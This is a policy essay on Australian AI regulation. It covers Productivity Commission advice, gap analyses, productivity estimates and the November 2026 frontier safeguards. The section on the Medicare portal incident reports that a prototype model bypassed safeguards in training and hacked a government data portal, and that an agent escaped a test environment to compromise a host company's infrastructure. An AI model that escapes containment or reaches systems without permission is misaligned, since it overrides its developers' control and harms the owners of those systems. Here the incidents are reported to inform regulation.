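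The Commission replied, correctly, that this is not true of all laws. Counting a truck driver's hours, for example, doesn't require examining an algorithm. It added that a single set of guardrails would be unnecessary for some high-risk uses, where liability is clear, and insufficient for others. But it conceded that the guardrails might solve some liability problems, and left it to gap analyses to determine which. ADM+S has the stronger argument in the job applicant's case, but she needs access to records and an explanation, and Parliament could provide for both in discrimination law. An overarching statute becomes attractive only if many other laws need the same change.

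Davis and his co-authors, of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, suggested another approach to liability, in which the law would presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects unless that person proves otherwise. The applicant would no longer have to explain how the software works internally. This would not suit every area of law, but it is a more specific answer to the fourth kind of gap than anything in the Commission's final report.

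### Reviews first, or both at once?

Most participants in the inquiry supported gap analyses but disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. Business groups generally wanted the government to finish the analyses before making any rules compulsory. Unions, child-safety groups and others wanted dedicated legislation sooner. The Law Council of Australia supported the analyses but had reservations about the pause.

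Davis and colleagues wanted to do both at once. They agreed with the Commission that technology-neutral law should be the default, and they did not ask for the committee's option 3. They preferred a framework law, like option 2, with common definitions that other Acts could depart from. But they called a review of the whole body of law "a Herculean task, and wholly unnecessary". They argued that a quick study of the most serious risks would be enough, because it was already largely clear that reform should start with the unfinished changes to the Privacy Act and the rules for automated government decisions that the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended. Waiting, they argued, would prolong uncertainty for business and make Parliament more likely to legislate in a hurry after a crisis.

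The Commission answered that the department had designed the 2024 guardrails without any gap analyses, so it could not show how they would fit with other law. That is a good reason not to enact the 2024 version unchanged, but it is a weak answer to the proposal to let the reviews shape the guardrails while both were still in draft.

The Commission argued that any new statute would bring uncertainty because courts would have to test it, whereas businesses already know the existing laws. But it had admitted in 2024 that waiting for courts to extend old rules to AI is also "slow and uncertain". For example, if no court has applied a decades-old discrimination statute to a ranking algorithm, the vendor has little certainty about how the statute applies.

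The government's September 2024 paper had already listed some gaps, such as laws that assume a human makes the decision or that don't cover the firm that built the AI system. How much waiting was justified depends partly on whether that list counted as a gap analysis. Sheard, Suzor and colleagues, in *Submission to Productivity Commission Pillar 3*, accused the Commission of disregarding both the gaps that extensive consultation had already identified and recent findings by regulators, departments and law reform bodies.

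The department's list falls short of the Commission's standard. A gap analysis has to take a particular use, compare its risk with the status quo, and check whether better guidance or enforcement would be enough. The department had described general weaknesses in the law without applying those steps. Its list still identified plausible problems. When the Treasury and the TGA looked closely at their own laws, both found uncertainty about who in the supply chain is responsible, much as the department had suggested. Both also thought they could deal with it by amending those laws, as the Commission had expected.

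### The reviews completed by December 2025

The 2024–25 Budget provided just under $40 million over five years for work on safe and responsible AI, including the effort to clarify and strengthen existing laws. By the time of its final report, the Productivity Commission knew of three completed reviews:

- **The medicines regulator.** The TGA found its legislation "largely appropriate" for AI, with some definitions and responsibilities in need of work.
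- **The health department.** It found that minor amendments might be necessary to clarify its legislation.
- **The Treasury.** It reviewed the Australian Consumer Law and found the problem with "manufacturer".

The Attorney-General's Department still had a standing group working on copyright. The Reserve Bank and the prudential regulator, which supervises banks and insurers, were monitoring AI but had announced no public reviews. In August the Productivity Commission had also said that some agencies were conducting internal reviews they had not announced. Outsiders can't check the quality of these reviews, and recommendation 1.1 would have the government publish them.

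The Commission recommended the TGA's review as a template. The TGA is an expert regulator and was examining mainly one Act, yet many of its findings called for further review or consultation, some of it running into 2026. The Commission wanted reviews across most areas of civil and criminal law. It called for urgency but proposed no deadline, and without one, treating AI-specific law as a "last resort" could mean a very long wait for any such law.

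None of the three completed reviews covered discrimination law, so the hiring tool had still not gone through the test. The employment law reviews that the government offered in April 2026 might come closer to testing it.

### The National AI Plan

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan aims to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The government chose to build on what it called Australia's "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" and moved away from the mandatory guardrails. The Productivity Commission welcomed both decisions.

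The government went further than the Commission's interim report, which had recommended pausing the guardrails and perhaps reviving them later for any harms that no other law could handle. But the final report said that "explicitly committing" to AI-specific regulation only as a last resort would add clarity, which implies that the government's plan contained no such commitment. The government had adopted the Commission's starting point without binding itself to the last-resort test, which left it freer to regulate AI directly later.

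The Commission may have influenced the government's plan, but the dates don't prove it. Its interim report had been public for four months when the plan appeared. Its final report can hardly have had much effect, since the Commission delivered it eight days after the plan appeared and released it on 19 December, according to the law firm Mallesons' note *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. Industry groups and the Coalition senators had also given the government similar advice, so it may have needed little persuading.

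## The risks of regulating too much and too little

The Productivity Commission expects AI to raise Australia's multifactor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% over ten years. That would add about $116 billion to GDP. Estimates from other studies range from 0.5% to 13%, and even the low end would be worth about $26 billion. The Commission did not estimate how much mandatory guardrails would have reduced the gain from AI.

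### How the Commission reached $116 billion

The calculation has four steps:

1. AI could help with about 20% of the tasks people do at work.
2. Using it would be profitable for about 70% of those tasks, so AI would reach 14% of economic activity.
3. Productivity in that 14% would rise by 16.4%.
4. Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives 2.3%.

The Commission converted this into a 4.3% rise in output per worker. Australia's GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, so the $116 billion is roughly the projected increase in a single year's output by the end of the decade, not a ten-year total.

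The second step accounts for most of the gap between this figure and the lowest estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed AI would be profitable for 23% of the exposed tasks. The Commission chose 70% because computing costs are falling and firms can rent a ready-made product instead of building their own. It also noted that most of the evidence on time saved came from older models, so the gain could well be larger.

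Regulation would mostly affect the second step too, by making some uses unprofitable or delaying them. If guardrails cut the use of AI by a tenth, they would cost about $12 billion a year on this arithmetic, but nobody has shown that they would cut it by even a hundredth. In its appendix on modelling, the Commission wrote that it had not been able to "directly estimate" the effects of AI reforms, and it offered the $116 billion as a benchmark instead. For privacy, it used a survey of what firms already spend to estimate that the Privacy Act costs larger businesses about $2 billion a year. It could not do the same for mandatory guardrails because no firm had ever had to comply with them.

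### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The Commission's evidence that regulation can do real damage came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It cited these findings, among others:

- Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that European firms cut their data storage by 26% relative to American firms.
- Jia and colleagues (2021) found that investment in technology ventures fell by 24% relative to the United States.
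- Koski and Valmari (2020) found that the profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points, again relative to the United States.
- Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the law halved the number of new apps entering the global market.

The first three use the United States as a comparison, so a worldwide slump would not be mistaken for an effect of the GDPR. The Commission acknowledged some limits to the evidence. Most of it is short-term, and firms may have adapted since. Growing market concentration may explain some, but not all, of the effects. Many American firms also had to comply with the GDPR, so the comparisons may understate its negative effects.

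This is decent evidence that a demanding law can hurt technology firms, but it doesn't easily apply to AI guardrails. The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, including a bakery with a mailing list, whereas the guardrails would have covered high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

The GDPR is also a technology-neutral law, the kind the Commission prefers, rather than an AI law. If it halved the number of new apps, neutrality does not keep costs down. The number of firms a law covers and how much it requires of them probably matter more.

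The figures also leave out the benefits of regulation. A firm that stores 26% less data may be doing what European lawmakers wanted, and some of the missing apps may have made their money by selling users' location data.

The Commission's point about small firms applies better to the guardrails. Small firms bore a proportionally heavier burden under the GDPR, and the guardrails would also have required records and assessments whose cost doesn't shrink much with firm size.

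### Firms that wanted an answer

The Commission argued that the mere threat of regulation can put firms off investing. The businesses it heard from mostly agreed that uncertainty was a problem, but they did not all want the same remedy.

The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment and favoured relying on existing law. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted the government to say whether and when the guardrails were still going ahead, who in the supply chain would be responsible, and what counted as high-risk. The health company Montu was most worried about overreach, but it also blamed its sector's hesitation on unclear liability and warned that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

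When the government moved away from the guardrails in December 2025, it answered MYOB's questions about whether and when they would apply. The question about responsibility remains, because existing law is also unclear on it. For a firm deciding whether to invest, the government probably chose the worst option by proposing ten compulsory duties and then leaving them undecided for almost fifteen months.

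### Does distrust hold back adoption?

Supporters of stronger rules also argue on economic grounds that people won't use AI if they don't trust it. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this case in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). Australian ministers had said much the same in July, when the government announced its AI safety priorities. The Productivity Commission also accepts that consistent regulation can build trust and encourage investment. If distrust cut the use of AI by a tenth, that would cost about $12 billion a year too.

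The Australian evidence for this is thin. Stanford University's AI Index, which the Commission cited, ranks Australians among the least optimistic about AI, alongside Americans, Germans and Britons. Yet the United States receives by far the most AI investment. In a 21-country survey that Ipsos conducted for Google, 49% of Australians had used AI in the past year, compared with an average of 48%.

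More recently, the small-business news site Dynamic Business reported a survey by the payroll company ADP in which 44% of Australian workers used AI several times a week, but only 13% expected it to have a positive effect on their job responsibilities over the coming year. People evidently use AI without feeling good about it, although none of these surveys measures how much more they would use it if they trusted it.

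Adoption among businesses varies much more with size. In early 2025, 82% of firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33% of those with fewer than five. The 2026 joint committee found that small and medium-sized businesses wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity. The Commission thought that Australia's low rate of business investment might partly explain why its firms lag behind those overseas. No mandatory guardrails were in force at the time, so the cost of complying with them can't explain the lag.

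### When waiting is expensive

The danger of delay depends on whether the harm can be repaired afterwards. If a hiring tool is biased for a year while an agency reviews discrimination law, some applicants lose jobs they should have had, but a court can award them compensation and the vendor can fix the tool. If an AI system helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, no later law will undo the harm. Harm can also spread widely before a review ends because, as the Commission itself acknowledged, AI makes some antisocial acts much cheaper.

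The Commission replied that gap analyses are a form of protection, and that making sure agencies properly apply existing laws is "a matter of urgency". This is a good answer for everyday harms, because discrimination law is already in force, while the EU's rules for high-risk uses have yet to start. A regulator that learns how to investigate hiring software could help applicants sooner than a new Act would.

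It is a poor answer where no existing regulator is responsible for the danger. Waiting for more information makes sense if the information will arrive before the harm does. Parliament can also repeal a bad law, as Colorado did before its AI Act took effect, although repeal won't undo the loss of companies that the law deterred people from starting. So there is a case for legislating early against severe and irreversible harms, but not for every use that the department would have called high-risk.

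The government began to make a similar distinction in July 2026. *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page on independent MP Kate Chaney's website, reports that Assistant Technology Minister Andrew Charlton separated the everyday harms of AI from "frontier risks" that could create new categories of harm. By then a frontier model had already broken into an Australian government website, but the public did not know.

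### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to Australia's universal health care system, according to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the model accessed both public and nonpublic files. The incident did not become public until September.

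OpenAI reported a similar incident on 21 July, in which one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, describes that case and examines how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system accesses data without permission.

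The Medicare incident shows a weakness in the advice of the Senate committee and the Productivity Commission, which both focus on *uses* of AI. A prototype in training has no users, so a gap analysis covering every use of AI in Australian health care would have missed this one.

The committee's Act would have fitted the case a little better, because it would have covered general-purpose models and the guardrails included duties to manage risks and secure systems. But the main checks, testing and a conformity assessment, only had to be completed by a model's release, and this model caused damage before then. The British committee found a similar gap in Britain's rules, where the missing measures included controls on training and "enforceable containment".

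Parliament had set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August, before the breach became public. On 12 October its members sent early advice to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). They wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. They also recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter.

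Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the company's apology to the inquiry. He said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop training if a model reached the internet in a way it shouldn't. He also said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, a rule for which OpenAI's own silence was a strong argument.

### The rapid review and the November 2026 safeguards

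The government commissioned a rapid review in September and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November, when Albanese said that the government had accepted all of them. The review asked the government to consider:

- making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions), with time limits
- criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation
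- changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

The word "consider" matters because, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out, the review itself created no reporting duty and set no start date.

Albanese went further the same day. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that legislation would set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Companies would have to:

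- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls through every stage of development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, companies would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

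The duty to maintain security controls during development matters most for the Medicare case because it would cover a model in training. Much of the rest looks similar to the ten guardrails.

The big difference is that the safeguards would bind a handful of very large companies, which presumably include neither the hiring software vendor nor the employer that rents its product. This would address most of the Commission's worry about small firms, but it would also remove most of the protection the committee wanted for people assessed by AI systems.

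The Commission pointed out that most AI training happens overseas, so Australian copyright law often doesn't apply to it. The safeguards would avoid this problem by applying to companies that operate in Australia. The government's leverage would then be access to the Australian market, and a company that disliked the terms could keep its best model out of the country. Australians would then lose some of the $116 billion, but companies seem unlikely to withhold a model over evaluation and incident reporting.

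### Do the safeguards pass the last-resort test?

Read literally, the Commission's test allows AI-specific rules only for "use cases of AI", so it is hard to apply to a model that nobody is using. It is more useful to ask whether existing or technology-neutral law could achieve the same result as AI-specific rules. Hacking is already a crime, but hacking offences generally require a person who intended to gain access and knew they had no permission. If a model breaks into a system without its developers' knowledge, there may be no such person. A new offence of failing to prevent a break-in could fill that gap without mentioning AI.

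The individual safeguards come out differently:

| Safeguard | Could a technology-neutral rule do the job? |
|---|---|
| Incident notification | Probably. Parliament could require any company whose software breaks into someone else's system to report it quickly. |
| Security controls in development | Partly. A general duty could cover anyone who tests software capable of attacking other systems, but it would bind few firms outside AI. |
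| Independent evaluation | Probably not. A duty to have all software independently tested would be absurdly broad. |

Incident notification is the safeguard that most clearly fails the test, although even OpenAI supports it. Independent evaluation is much more intrusive but has a better claim to be a last resort.

That suggests the neutrality condition is less useful here than for hiring software. The Commission's worries about discouraging new tools and leaving loopholes matter little for frontier models, since no older tool breaks out of its own training environment. On a sensible reading, the safeguards pass as a package because they address a specific danger that existing law handles badly and apply to the few companies able to control it.

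The Commission deserves some credit for the rapid review's method. The review examined a particular risk before the government announced its law, much as a gap analysis should, and took about two months. But it began only after a model had broken into a government system, whereas the Commission had called for reviews to start before harm occurred.

### What is still only a plan

Parliament has not yet passed the safeguards, and on 20 November EconoTimes still described the regulator as planned. An earlier package of national AI standards, which Albanese announced in July, covers the energy use of data centres and payment for Australian creatives, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, with legislation due in parliament in early 2027. If the safeguards follow the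 same schedule, they will reach parliament more than six months after the breach.

The July announcement drew criticism from both directions, SBS reported. Opposition Leader Angus Taylor said the office would create "more bureaucracy" and slow the adoption of AI. Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that it would have no statutory powers. The November plan for a regulator with penalties partly meets Shoebridge's objection, at least for frontier companies.

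For everyday harms, the government has stayed much closer to the Commission's approach. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* lists five areas of work from July: a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer law, and a framework for automated decisions. Most of these extend or review general law. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre called the July standards and the new office a good starting point, but said risks such as deepfakes, misinformation and unsafe health apps needed much more work.

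The 2026 joint committee delivered its final report in November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported the planned regulator and called for a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It also wanted companies to pay creators whose work trains their models, and to face penalties if they don't. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* adds that the members supported training frontier models in Australia, subject to conditions on the companies.

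The joint committee asked the government only to encourage employers to consult staff before introducing AI, after hearing that workers often felt managers had imposed it on them. The 2024 committee went further, calling for an AI Act to cover workers' rights. The Productivity Commission noted that enterprise agreements must already contain clauses on consultation about major workplace changes, but unions say those clauses are inadequate for AI. Consultation protects existing employees, so it would do little for a job applicant whom the software rejects.
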